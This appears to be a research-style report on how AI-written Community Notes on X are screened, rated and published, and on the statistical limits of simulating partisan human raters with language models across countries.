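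Human judgment doesn't remove every problem. The Habermas Machine has no fact-checking, so a misinformed group can agree on a misinformed statement. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that aiming for endorsement in much larger groups could produce short, bland statements, and Li and colleagues have a similar concern about Community Notes. People in a group of five can easily tell whether a statement reflects what they all wrote, but nobody can do that for 1,000 opinions without help, so a group that large might approve a statement that misrepresents many of its members.

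## How does screening by a model change the human ratings that follow?

Screening changes human ratings mostly by determining which notes people rate. Raters spend less time on notes that would have failed, but nobody finds out when the model blocks a note that people would have approved. Screening may also affect who rates and how strictly they judge, but there is much less evidence on this.

X's own AI writer is the best-documented case of this kind of screening. As with the Habermas Machine, models select what people see, and those people make the final judgment.

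### How X screens AI-written notes

X's writer, called the Community Writer, submits notes through the same public interface as AI writers built by outside developers. Miller and colleagues describe how it worked in June 2026:

1. *Qualifying.* Before raters see anything from a new AI writer, the interface checks the writer's 50 most recent submissions. Nearly all need working links and must be free of abuse. The interface also scores them with the outcome predictor ClaimOpinion. At least 30% of the notes have to score higher than the weakest fifth of published notes, and no more than 30% can score as low as the weakest twentieth.
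2. *Choosing posts.* The interface supplies posts that users have flagged, for example by requesting a note or asking Grok whether a post is true. The largest feed has about 24,400 posts a day. The Notable Post Model uses each post's content, author and engagement to predict whether anyone's note on it will be published. It passed 17.1% of the largest feed.
3. *Drafting.* Two versions of Grok research the post and write up to three drafts each. ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each version.
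4. *Rejecting drafts.* The Helpfulness Rejector, a customized Grok model, predicts whether a draft would reach helpful status. It is stricter when fewer users have asked for a note. Other rejectors compare the draft with the writer's recent successes and failures, and check its sources against screenshots.
5. *Deleting notes.* The Deletion Model checks a note's ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem to be failing. It has to be more confident to act on three or four ratings than on five or more.

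In four weeks, the Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 posts from the largest feed but submitted notes for only 8,981 of them, so human raters never saw most of its drafts. X published a note on 946 of the posts.

None of the models that screen a note before people rate it simulates left-wing and right-wing raters. ClaimOpinion, for example, returns a single score for a note and a post, according to X's developer documentation. The process doesn't take viewpoints into account until the Deletion Model, which uses real people's ratings.

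In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones, while its notes received 22% of ratings. Other writers' notes received about 3.8 times as many ratings per published note. Miller and colleagues run the system they evaluate, but outsiders can check these shares in X's public data. Some of the saving is automatic, because a deleted note stops collecting ratings. The figures show that screening saves raters' time, but not how many good notes it blocks.

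### The notes that nobody rates

Suppose AI writers draft 1,000 notes, of which 100 would win approval from both camps. A screening model passes 80 of those 100 and 180 of the other 900.

| | Would win approval | Would not | Total | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drafts | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Passed to raters | 80 | 180 | 260 | 31% |
| Blocked | 20 | 720 | 740 | 3% |

Screening leaves raters with 740 fewer notes to judge and triples the approval rate among the notes they judge. But they never see the 20 good notes in the bottom row, so the developer can't use their ratings to fill in that row.

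This problem is known in machine learning as selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the formal version to a 2017 paper, and a closely related problem in medicine to 1983. If doctors give a definitive test only to patients who already look ill, they can't tell how many of the others they have misjudged.

Retraining the screen on the new ratings doesn't solve the problem, because the notes it blocked were never rated. Suppose the 1,000 drafts include 50 whose only source is another post on X. The screen has learned that such notes fail, so it blocks all 50, including the 20 good notes it missed. Raters would have approved 40% of this group, compared with 31% of the notes that passed. But none of the 50 are among the 260 rated notes, so the new training data contains no evidence of the mistake. The example is plausible, since in Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking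 in the Wild*, human-written notes that linked to X posts received slightly better ratings than other human-written notes with as many links.

Retraining can make a mistake worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with an extreme example in which every case would turn out well but only one in ten has a certain feature. The model's only setting is the weight it gives that feature, and it accepts only cases with the feature. Since all of those turn out well, retraining pushes the weight to its maximum. If every outcome were visible, the best weight would be zero. They propose assuming nearly the worst about rejected cases, within limits set by outside knowledge. In a lending simulation, this worked almost as well as having all the outcomes. To use this method, a platform would need to know roughly how often raters would approve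 the notes it blocks.

Testing the screen on rated notes is also misleading. Every approved note must have passed the screen, so the screen appears to miss no good notes, when it actually misses 20% of them. But its overall accuracy appears lower than it is. It makes the right decision on about 800 of the 1,000 drafts (80%), but on only about 80 of the 260 rated ones (31%).

These biases can lead a developer to choose the wrong model. For example, a new screen might pass 90 of the 100 good notes, including the 20 that the old one blocked, and no more bad notes than before. A test on the rated notes would still favor the old screen, because it passes all 80 of the good ones and the new screen passes only 70. The Supernotes experiment had a similar limitation, because it included only posts for which the model had predicted a high score.

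### How many good notes does screening miss?

X has a partial safeguard, because people and other AI writers can still write notes on posts that the Community Writer skips. The Notable Post Model learns from notes by all writers, so a published note on a skipped post shows that skipping it was a mistake.

These notes also give an idea of how often the model is wrong. In June 2026, the largest feed contained 73.4% of all posts that received a published human note. After the Notable Post Model filtered the feed, it contained 55.8% of them, so the model dropped about a quarter of the posts it should have kept. The final loss is probably smaller, because a post can return through a smaller feed as more users flag it, and the smallest feed has no such filter.

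However, this safeguard works only if somebody else writes a note. 42% of posts with a published note had no note proposed by a person. If the Notable Post Model had dropped one of those posts and no other AI writer had covered it, the post would have entered the training data as one without a published note. The model would then be trained on its own mistake as if it were a correct prediction.

The rejector that uses recent successes and failures has even less protection, because all its examples come from the Community Writer's own submissions, which exclude drafts that the other rejectors blocked. The examples of failure also include notes that the Deletion Model removed early. If 70% of raters in each camp would like a note and raters arrive in random order, the first three raters will all dislike it 2.7% of the time. The Deletion Model might then remove a good note, and the rejector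 could treat it as an example of what to block.

Li and Bakker provide a second estimate of missed notes. They ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It skipped 29.0% of posts because it classified them as not needing a note, and 6.9% because it found too little evidence. People later wrote notes that X published on 7.8% of the first group and 12.2% of the second.

That is about three missed posts for every 100 the writer considered, while X published the writer's notes on at most about eight of every 100. The writer might not have produced good notes on those three, but good notes may also have been possible on other posts where nobody wrote one. When the writer skipped a post for lack of evidence, the limitation was sometimes its own. People wrote notes on 94% of the sports posts it skipped for this reason.

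### Are AI-written notes published more often?

Studies disagree about whether X publishes AI-written notes more often than human ones, mainly because they compare different sets of notes. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the American think tank R Street Institute, covers 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) also compares all notes over a period. Li and Bakker compare 1,614 notes by their own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

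| Comparison | AI notes published | Human notes published |
|---|---|---|
| R Street, all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De, Slaughter and colleagues, all notes from February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker, same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Same, notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Same, notes written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |

*The choice of posts* probably explains much of R Street's result. People can write a note on any post, including obscure ones that few raters will see. AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged, and X lowers their daily limit if their notes do badly. X published 18.0% of human notes on the posts that Li and Bakker's AI writer chose. That is twice the rate for human notes in general and the same as R Street's rate for AI notes. The comparison is rough because the studies cover different months and Li and Bakker's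 writer had access only to English posts. R Street also found that AI notes did better than human notes within each topic, such as politics (15.8% compared with 5.7%), but posts on the same topic can differ greatly in how many people see them.

AI notes are at a disadvantage on posts that also have human notes because they tend to appear later and receive fewer ratings. AI writers have to wait until enough users flag a post, and 66.0% of human notes on the shared posts came before Li and Bakker's AI notes. The median human note received 51 ratings, and the median AI note received 22. A note effectively needs about ten ratings to be published, so the 30% of AI notes and 14% of human notes with fewer had almost no chance. Excluding those notes reduces the gap from 5.0 percentage points to 2.2.

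Li and Bakker also blame the scoring formula's penalty on notes with few ratings. But a note with 22 ratings keeps about 99% of its score, by the calculation in the discussion of Supernotes, so the minimum number of ratings seems to matter more.

The gap disappears among notes with at least 30 ratings, but that comparison has its own bias: publication brings in more ratings, so it partly selects notes that succeeded. Comparing AI and human notes written within an hour of each other avoids this bias, and the small difference there could easily be due to chance. However, only 12% of the AI notes had a human note that close in time.

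### What raters on each side thought

AI notes have a clearer advantage in individual ratings than in publication rates. For each group of raters, Li and Bakker calculated the average share of helpful ratings per note.

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% |

All three groups rated AI notes higher than human notes, but the advantage was half as large on the right as on the left. The midpoint between the left's and right's ratings was about 68% for human notes and 76% for AI notes, while the gap between the two sides was less than 1 point for human notes and more than 6 for AI notes. AI notes would still rank higher under maximum equal approval because both sides rated them higher, but human notes would rank higher under a rule based only on the gap.

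Li and Bakker also fitted a statistical model of how the advantage varies with the rater factor. They estimate that the advantage disappears at about 0.55 on the right but only at about −1.0 on the left. The exact points depend on the curve they chose, but the estimates suggest that raters far to the right don't prefer AI notes.

The difference is much smaller when the same person rates both notes on a post. In 71.0% of these comparisons, the person gave both notes the same rating. They preferred the AI note in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%. On the helpfulness scores that X uses for publication, the AI note scored higher in only 46.4% of comparisons when each post counted equally, though this figure includes the AI notes' disadvantage of arriving late. The evidence therefore supports only a small advantage for AI notes among the people who rate them.

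Overall results for AI writers can also hide big differences between them. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) found that some bots did much better than others, although AI and human notes overall did about equally well once people had rated them.

### R Street's estimate of unpublished good notes

R Street also reports that, among notes that received a final verdict, raters found 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes helpful. It treats these rates as a measure of quality and uses them to estimate that X would publish 6,193 more notes if people rated the 7,040 AI notes that lack enough ratings.

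The estimate of 6,193 more published notes is probably far too high, for the same reason that testing a screen on rated notes is misleading. The 88.8% leaves out about 15,500 other AI notes that had no verdict because a filter had blocked them for one-sided support, and the filter would surely block some of the 7,040 too. If we count the blocked notes as failures, X published about 26% of the AI notes it had finished assessing. Applying that rate to the 7,040 gives about 1,800 more published notes.

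Li and Bakker's data support the lower estimate. Among their AI notes with at least 30 ratings, X had published 27.9% and rejected 0.6%. R Street's measure would give those notes a 98% success rate, even though X had not published most of them.

R Street's efficiency figures also need careful reading. AI notes received 304 ratings for each note published, while human notes received 908. The gap arose because AI notes were published twice as often and received a third fewer ratings each (about 55 instead of 81). At least some of the shortfall in ratings per note may be due to AI notes arriving late, which wouldn't make them more efficient.

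### Does screening change who rates?

If screening makes some contributors rate more and others leave, the scores could change even if no one's opinions do. The closest evidence comes from a different feature, Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026. Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. De, Slaughter and colleagues studied 19,146 versions of these notes.

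The people who rated these notes had given 936 ratings on average, compared with 252 for people who rated other notes, and 83.3% had earned the right to write notes. They were also more clearly divided into two political camps. Only 40.9% of people who rated a note's first version came back to rate the second, so a largely new group rated each revision.

So the type of note can affect who rates it, but this comparison doesn't test screening. Collaborative Notes require more work from contributors than ordinary notes do, and only experienced writers can start one. Those differences alone may explain the result. If screening did attract more partisan raters, it could reduce the benefit of AI notes, since Li and Bakker found that their advantage was smaller among people further from the center.

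Screening could also keep people involved. Miller and colleagues suggest that contributors find it satisfying when X displays a note they rated. Of the ratings on Community Writer notes, 29% go to notes that X displays, compared with 17% for notes by top writers. Miller and colleagues don't test whether this higher share makes people rate more.

Comparing contributors before and after AI writers arrived wouldn't be enough to show how screening changes human ratings, because other things were changing too. The news site Indicator reported that the number of people writing at least one note a month fell by 8.4% in 2025, and AI writers were absent for most of that year. It also found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

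### What do raters come to expect?

Raters who mostly see good notes might become more trusting or harder to please. Suppose in the earlier example they become more trusting and approve 18 of the 180 bad notes that pass the screen. The approval rate rises from 31% to 38%, which could be mistaken for an improvement in the notes. A model retrained on these ratings would also learn to treat the 18 bad notes as good.

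The leniency term in the Community Notes formula partly corrects for changes in a rater's leniency, but it adjusts slowly. It also can't correct for raters who become more lenient only toward AI notes, because each rater has a single leniency score.

Raters know which notes come from AI writers because X labels them. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), people in a representative British sample judged an article less accurate when a label said AI had written it. By contrast, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found no significant difference in how much labeled and unlabeled messages changed people's support for a policy. Rating a note is more like judging accuracy than changing one's mind about a policy, so the label may somewhat lower the ratings AI notes receive. But neither experiment studied people who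 rate AI notes regularly.

Some contributors object to AI in principle. De, Slaughter and colleagues classified 4.8% of suggestions on Collaborative Notes as resistance to the use of AI. A more common complaint about AI notes is that the post didn't need one. R Street found this reason in 50.6% of unfavorable ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. AI writers often correct jokes or miss a post's real point, and raters who see many such notes could start dismissing AI notes without reading them closely.

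R Street suggests that raters have adapted to AI notes, because the typical time to a verdict fell from about 7.5 hours to 5 over the seven months. But the writers and the posts they covered also changed in that time, and R Street acknowledges that its data can't show whether raters judge a note differently when they know it comes from AI.

Errors that pass the screen can also do harm before raters reach a verdict. In October 2025, an AI writer proposed a note wrongly saying that a new video of a protest in Boston was from 2017. Contributors never approved the note, but according to CJR, screenshots of it spread and led Senator Ted Cruz to publish a post that he later deleted.

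### A randomized test

None of the studies above randomly varied whether raters saw screened notes, so they can't separate the effect of screening from other changes. X allows the Community Writer to submit a second draft on a randomly chosen 10% of posts. But both drafts have passed every rejector, so this doesn't show how people would rate the notes that the rejectors block.

Letting a random sample of blocked notes through would supply those ratings, but testing whether screening changes the raters themselves requires randomizing the raters. X could randomly assign half of a group of contributors to see only notes that pass the screen, and the other half to see blocked notes as well. After two months, both halves would rate the same test notes, some written by people and some by AI. Since the notes would be the same, any difference in ratings beyond chance would have to come from the raters.

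That difference could still arise either because people changed how they rate or because certain people stopped rating. X could check by comparing who left each half of the experiment and how those who stayed had rated before it began. It should report the results separately for each camp, because a change on only one side would shift the midpoint.

X could collect enough ratings to run the test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in helpful ratings from 60% to 62%, it would need about 9,300 ratings from each camp in each half, or about 37,000 in all. It would need somewhat more if each person rated several notes, because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. Li and Bakker's study used 108,169 ratings.

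The two halves would still see the same published notes on X, which could make the measured effect smaller than the real one. X would also have to keep the test notes unpublished until both halves had rated them, because people rate a note differently once it is published.

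## Does the method work where politics has more than two camps?

The method works less well where politics has more than two camps. If a simulation includes only two of them, a text can score well even though a third camp rejects it. Language models can simulate more camps, but in European tests they were much less accurate about some parties than others, and usually least accurate about the radical right.

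### What a two-party simulation assumes

A simulation with one left-wing and one right-wing camp assumes that political disagreement falls along a single left-right line. It also assumes that "left" and "right" mean much the same thing everywhere, and that the training text covers both camps well enough for the model to imitate them.

Reducing a multiparty election to two sides can leave out major political camps. To test models' political lean, *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections* (2025) reduced each of ten European elections to a choice between one left-wing and one right-wing candidate. In France the choice was between Jean-Luc Mélenchon and Marine Le Pen, which left out President Emmanuel Macron's centrist camp.

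Suppose a country has three camps and a designer simulates only A and B.

| | Camp A | Camp B | Camp C | Midpoint of A and B | Average of all three | Least favorable camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.2 |
| Text 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

Text 1 wins easily if the designer ignores camp C, but loses if C is included. Merging C into B doesn't help much. If C makes up 30% of the merged camp, that camp's approval of text 1 is 0.55 and the average of that and A's approval is 0.675, so text 1 still wins.

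Simulating every camp has a drawback too. If a text's score is the approval of its least favorable camp, adding camps lowers the score even when they all like the text equally. Suppose every camp's real approval is 0.6 and the simulation's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of two estimates is 0.54 on average, the lowest of three is 0.52, and the lowest of seven is 0.46. A threshold chosen for two camps would therefore be too strict for seven.

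The Community Notes formula has a different problem with a third camp, because its predicted rating changes at a constant rate along the axis. If three camps sit at −1, 0 and +1, the middle camp's predicted rating is always halfway between the other two, so the formula can't represent a text that the center likes and both ends dislike. If approval is 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3 in three camps of equal size, the simplified fit used earlier gives an intercept of 0.5 and a factor of 0, so the text looks moderately popular with everyone. Representing every possible pattern of approval among k camps can take k − 1 axes.

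Real votes sometimes split this way. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) uses votes from 2024, including one on a European digital identity system. The center-left, liberal and center-right groups supported it, while the radical left, the Greens and the two groups furthest to the right opposed it.

Left-right labels can also mislead. Poland's Law and Justice party is on the right, but it supports several economically left-leaning policies. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) placed Polish X users on a mainly economic left-right scale. The order came out reversed, and users whose profiles suggested they were right-wing fell toward the left end. A model that relies on American associations could therefore give a "right-wing"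 Polish persona the wrong views on welfare.

Camps can also change quickly. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues, 2026) cites a Czech panel study of the 2021 election in which about 370,000 voters moved from one opposition alliance to another late in the campaign. A model trained mostly on text from before such a shift would simulate the camps as they used to be.

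### Does the Community Notes axis match politics in other countries?

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested whether the axis that Community Notes infers from ratings matches real political divisions in 13 countries. They fitted the basic formula to 133 million ratings submitted up to March 2025. Separately, they estimated X users' positions on two scales, left to right and hostility to elites, using an expert survey of parties and the members of parliament each user followed.

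X doesn't reveal which accounts belong to raters, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested whether the politics of the people whose posts were being corrected predicted if the note factor was positive or negative. The table shows the results for eight countries as AUC scores, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The "main divide" is the dimension that best explains which politicians people in that country follow.

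| | Main divide | Left-right | Hostility to elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Germany | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| United States | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| France | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Japan | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Brazil | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Argentina | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Israel | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

The axis matched the main national divide fairly well, with an average of 0.81 across 13 countries. But that divide isn't always between left and right. In Argentina and Israel, hostility to elites predicted the sign of the note factor better than left-right position did. In Brazil, neither scale predicted it as well as the main divide did. Simulating left-wing and right-wing Argentines would therefore divide raters along a different line from the one the algorithm mostly uses there.

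The test checks only which side of zero a note falls on, so a high score doesn't mean that a country has only two camps. It also covers only authors who follow several politicians and whose posts were still online. Authors had deleted 33.4% of posts with a published note, compared with 15.1% of posts with only unpublished notes.

The axis may also partly reflect American politics. Notes on right-wing accounts' posts tended to fall on the same side of zero in every country, although nothing in the formula requires this. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute this to the fact that X fits all countries together and many people rate notes from more than one country. Of the people who had rated a Japanese note, 59.6% had also rated an American one, while only 7.3% of those who had rated an American note had rated a Japanese one. A Japanese rater's position could therefore partly reflect that person's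 views on American politics.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks.

| Election | Election notes published | All notes published |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

They argue that Community Notes neglects polarizing content by design, because even a factual note goes unpublished if the camps can't agree on it. These figures don't separate accurate notes from bad ones, so some of the gap may be due to notes that should not have been published. The gap was widest in the United States, which suggests that having more parties doesn't in itself make election notes harder to publish, though four elections are too few to be sure.

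In Brazil, X had published a note on only 0.8% of President Lula's posts that had a proposed note, and on 0.9% of those by his rival Jair Bolsonaro. An accurate simulator of Brazilian raters would have to predict that nearly all of these notes would go unpublished, whichever politician they corrected.

### How accurately do models simulate other parties?

Kreutner and colleagues ran the most detailed test by party, simulating 710 members of the European Parliament in 47 votes. Each persona included the member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European group. The researchers gave the model a speech from each group's representative, with names and parties removed, and had it vote for, vote against or abstain. The votes took place after the stated end of Llama 3.1's training data, so that data shouldn't have included the results.

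The table shows weighted F1 scores (1 is perfect) for the best setup, which used Llama 3.1 70B. The last column shows the score for predicting that everyone votes in favor.

| Group | Simulated votes | Always "for" |
|---|---|---|
| The Left (radical left) | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Greens/EFA | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| S&D (center-left) | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Renew (liberal) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| EPP (center-right) | 0.80 | 0.76 |
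| ECR (conservative right) | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| ID (far right) | 0.53 | 0.14 |

The high scores for S&D and Renew are weak evidence of the simulation's quality. The last column implies that their members voted in favor more than 90% of the time, so a program that ignored the personas would have done about as well. The personas helped most with ECR and ID, but the simulation was still least accurate for those two groups.

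The model also made different mistakes about the two right-wing groups, ECR and ID. It wrongly expected ECR to support some environmental proposals, such as one on the energy performance of buildings, and ID to oppose others, such as new rules on ozone-depleting substances. If a designer merged the two groups into a single "right", some of these errors would cancel and a test of the merged camp would miss them. The model also never predicted that most of a group would abstain, although most ID members did so several times.

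Kreutner and colleagues then replaced the speeches with versions that argued the opposite. Personas from the radical left and the two right-wing groups changed their votes much more often than centrist personas did. Simulated raters from those camps may therefore be too easily swayed by the arguments in a note.

Politicians are probably easier to simulate than voters, because they have public records and usually follow a party line. Neruda and colleagues simulated 3,880 respondents to a Czech survey. The prompts gave ten facts about each person, such as age, education, district and income, but not their party or their views on policy. Four OpenAI models estimated how likely each person was to vote in the 2021 election, and for whom.

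The best models' national vote shares were off by about 2.5 percentage points per party. That is similar to the error in late pre-election polls, but it is large for a small party, since the average share across the nine options was 11%. GPT-4.1 was off by 0.5 points when asked for the result directly, so its training data must have included the outcome, which may have helped the simulation. The smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, gave 61% of the respondents a zero chance of voting.

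For bridging, it matters more whether the model can identify which parties share supporters. GPT-4o did this quite well. When it rated people likely to vote for SPOLU, a center-right alliance, it also tended to rate them likely to vote for the alliance of the Pirates and the Mayors (a correlation of 0.76). It rated a different group likely to vote for ANO, the populist party then in government. Real voters' movements between parties showed similar blocs. But Neruda and colleagues call elections an easy case because so many articles describe who votes for whom. Much less has been written about which Czechs would find a particular correction helpful.

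The evidence on German voters is older. *Vox populi, vox AI?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz, 2025) used GPT-3.5 to predict how they would vote and found a bias toward the Greens and the Left party. The model captured "typical" voters but missed more complex reasons for a person's choice.

These differences may arise because models are less familiar with how some parties write. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) measured how well ten models predicted the wording of party programs in ten languages. In each language, the party family whose text a model predicted best got 4 points and the one it predicted worst got 0, so equal treatment would give every family 2. The table shows the average across the ten models.

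| Party family | Average points |
|---|---|
| Social democratic | 3.1 |
| Conservative | 2.6 |
| Socialist and other left | 1.9 |
| Liberal | 1.8 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.6 |

Nationalist and radical-right parties ranked last with every model. In Portugal, for instance, Llama 3.1 70B needed about 20% more information to encode a sentence from the program of Chega, a far-right party, than one of similar length from the Socialists. The ranking was similar before and after chat training, so Lerner and Yvon trace the problem to the original training on large amounts of text.

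A model can assign low probability to a party's style and still predict what its supporters think, so these scores don't measure the accuracy of personas. But they are consistent with the poor results for ECR and ID, and with the larger errors for Republicans in some American tests. Conservative parties did well, however, so the problem doesn't extend to the right as a whole.

Models may also give plausible answers about politics they don't know well. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, asked six models to reconstruct the official reasons for 15 Romanian bills. The models did well on standard bills, such as those that put EU directives into national law, but invented plausible reasons for politically unusual ones. A simulated Romanian rater could likewise give a confident rating based on invented local politics.

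These tests are all European. The Singaporean survey described earlier provides some evidence from Asia, but its accuracy figures cover all respondents together, so they don't show which political camps the model got wrong.

### Small language communities have fewer ratings

Simulated raters would be most useful in languages with few human raters. *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) covers 671,358 notes from September 2024 to June 2025. Five languages accounted for more than 90% of them. Only 391 notes were in Hindi, although India is among the countries with the most posts on X. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no published notes.

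Andreou and Sirivianos examined whether small communities lose out because of the bridging rule or because they have too few ratings. The last column of the table shows the estimated share of notes X would have published if each language's notes had the same distribution of rating counts as notes overall.

| | Notes | Median ratings per note | Published | Published, adjusted for ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
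| All languages | 2,334,630 | 37 | 10.85% | 10.85% |
| Japanese | 180,687 | 43 | 14.70% | 13.45% |
| Hindi | 2,540 | 31 | 8.39% | 9.29% |
| Greek | 1,921 | 19 | 7.76% | 11.68% |
| Korean | 916 | 15 | 14.19% | 22.83% |

The adjustment removes the Greek shortfall, so the main problem there seems to be a lack of ratings. Hindi notes remain below average, perhaps because of their topics or the mix of people who rate them. The adjustment is imperfect because publication itself brings in more ratings.

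More ratings would help Greek notes, and a language model could supply any number of simulated ones. But little data exists to train or test such a model. Even if Greek notes averaged 100 ratings each, the total would be about 192,000, less than a tenth of the 2.1 million ratings used to develop the Supernotes jury.

Testing is harder still, because X had published only 149 of the Greek notes. If a designer reserved the most recent tenth for testing, as De and colleagues did for Supernotes, the test set would contain about 15 notes. A simulator that correctly identified 10 of the 15 could have a true success rate from about 42% to 85%.

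### Local camps, local ratings or local people?

The easiest remedy is to replace "left" and "right" with *country-specific camps*, the parties or blocs that matter in each country. In one of Kreutner and colleagues' tests, a small model scored 0.681 when given only a politician's name, 0.722 when also given the national party, and 0.728 with every attribute. The party label therefore accounted for most of the improvement. But the designer has to update the camps as parties change, and a better label doesn't help much if the model knows little about the party.

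*Learning the factors from local ratings* avoids labels. A designer could fit the formula to one country's notes, with more than one axis if the data support it. This would keep opinions about American politics from affecting the results. It looks feasible for Japanese, which has 180,687 notes. X already has separate scoring models for newer regions and for communities that don't speak English, but none of the 149 published Greek notes got its status from one of X's models for specific groups.

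A local fit could matter for Greek in particular, because Greek notes divide raters less than average along the left-right axis and more along the second axis, which may reflect trust in institutions. But the estimates would be unreliable with so few Greek ratings.

*Local human panels* are the slowest option, but they can reveal what a camp thinks even if the model has had little exposure to that camp. They need more readers as the number of camps grows. Stray and colleagues had about nine or ten readers per side for each chatbot answer, so seven camps would require 63 to 70 readers per text. That is too many to recruit for every note, but a panel could rate a sample.

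For Greek and Hindi, a panel should come first, because without one a designer can't tell whether the simulated camps resemble real ones. Andreou and Sirivianos also recommend recruiting more raters in underserved languages. They suggest that machine translation could let more people rate each note, but a left-wing Brazilian's rating wouldn't show whether a note appeals to the Greek left.

Lowering the number of ratings a note needs would be a riskier way to publish more notes. Andreou and Sirivianos warn that small pools of raters are the easiest for a coordinated group to take over. Where the pool is too small for bridging to work, they recommend fact-checking that doesn't depend on agreement between camps.

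## How should simulated ratings be checked against human ones and combined with them?

The best check on simulated ratings is to have people rate a random sample of the same texts. The differences between the two sets of ratings measure the simulation's average error and can be used to correct its overall result. This correction works for the average over many texts but not for the rating of a single text. A platform that relies on simulated ratings therefore also needs regular checks, and it has to decide whether only people should have the final vote.

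### Correcting an average

The correction is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for research where predictions are cheap and real measurements are scarce. For an average, it is the same as the "difference estimator" from survey sampling:

corrected average = average simulated rating over all texts + average of (human rating − simulated rating) over the texts that people also rated

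Suppose simulated conservatives give 10,000 texts an average approval of 0.62. Real conservatives then rate a random 200 of those texts, and their ratings average 0.08 lower than the simulated ratings of the same texts. The corrected estimate is 0.62 − 0.08 = 0.54.

Simulated ratings need a separate correction for each camp. Suppose simulated liberals average 0.70 and simulated conservatives 0.62. On the samples that people also rated, real liberals average 0.02 higher than simulated ones, and real conservatives 0.08 lower. The corrected averages are then 0.72 and 0.54, so the midpoint falls from 0.66 to 0.63 and the gap grows from 0.08 to 0.18. Applying a single correction of −0.03 to both camps would fix the midpoint but leave the gap at 0.08.

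The method doesn't assume that the simulation is any good, but it does make assumptions about the human ratings. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, explain two that matter here:

- *The sample must be random.* If volunteers choose which texts to rate, the simulation's errors on those texts may differ from its errors on the rest. The average of the human ratings alone would be biased too.
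- *The simulator must not have trained on the same ratings.* Otherwise its errors on the sample will look too small, and so will the correction and the margin of error. X publishes its ratings, so a recent language model may already have seen them. Fresh ratings are safer.

### How many human ratings does a simulation save?

The formula above relies on the simulation fully, which can make the estimate less precise than the human ratings alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight, λ, to prevent this:

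corrected average = human average on the sample + λ × (simulated average on all texts − simulated average on the sample)

Suppose that on the 200 texts, conservatives averaged 0.52 and the simulation 0.60. The simulation averaged 0.62 on all 10,000 texts, which suggests that the sampled texts are slightly less popular than the full set. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.52 + 0.02 = 0.54, as before. With λ = 0.5 it is 0.53, and with λ = 0 it ignores the simulation and is 0.52. No fixed λ biases the estimate, but some values make it vary more from sample to sample. If simulated ratings are plentiful and vary as much as human ones, the best λ equals the correlation between the two.

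Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a rule of thumb for the saving at the best λ, where ρ is that correlation:

human ratings needed with the simulation / human ratings needed without it ≈ 1 − ρ²

With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.75, so 150 human ratings combined with the simulation give as precise an estimate as 200 without it. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.4, the margin of error for the 200 conservative ratings shrinks from about ±0.055 to ±0.048.

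The table shows what 100 human ratings are worth at other correlations, again assuming plentiful simulations that vary as much as human ratings do.

| Correlation between human and simulated ratings | Worth of 100 human ratings, λ = 1 | Worth of 100 human ratings, best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 107 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 167 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 526 |

A designer who relies fully on the simulation gains nothing at a correlation of 0.5 and loses a third of the human ratings' value at 0.25. The latter is about the highest correlation Fan and colleagues found when general models scored Weibo notes.

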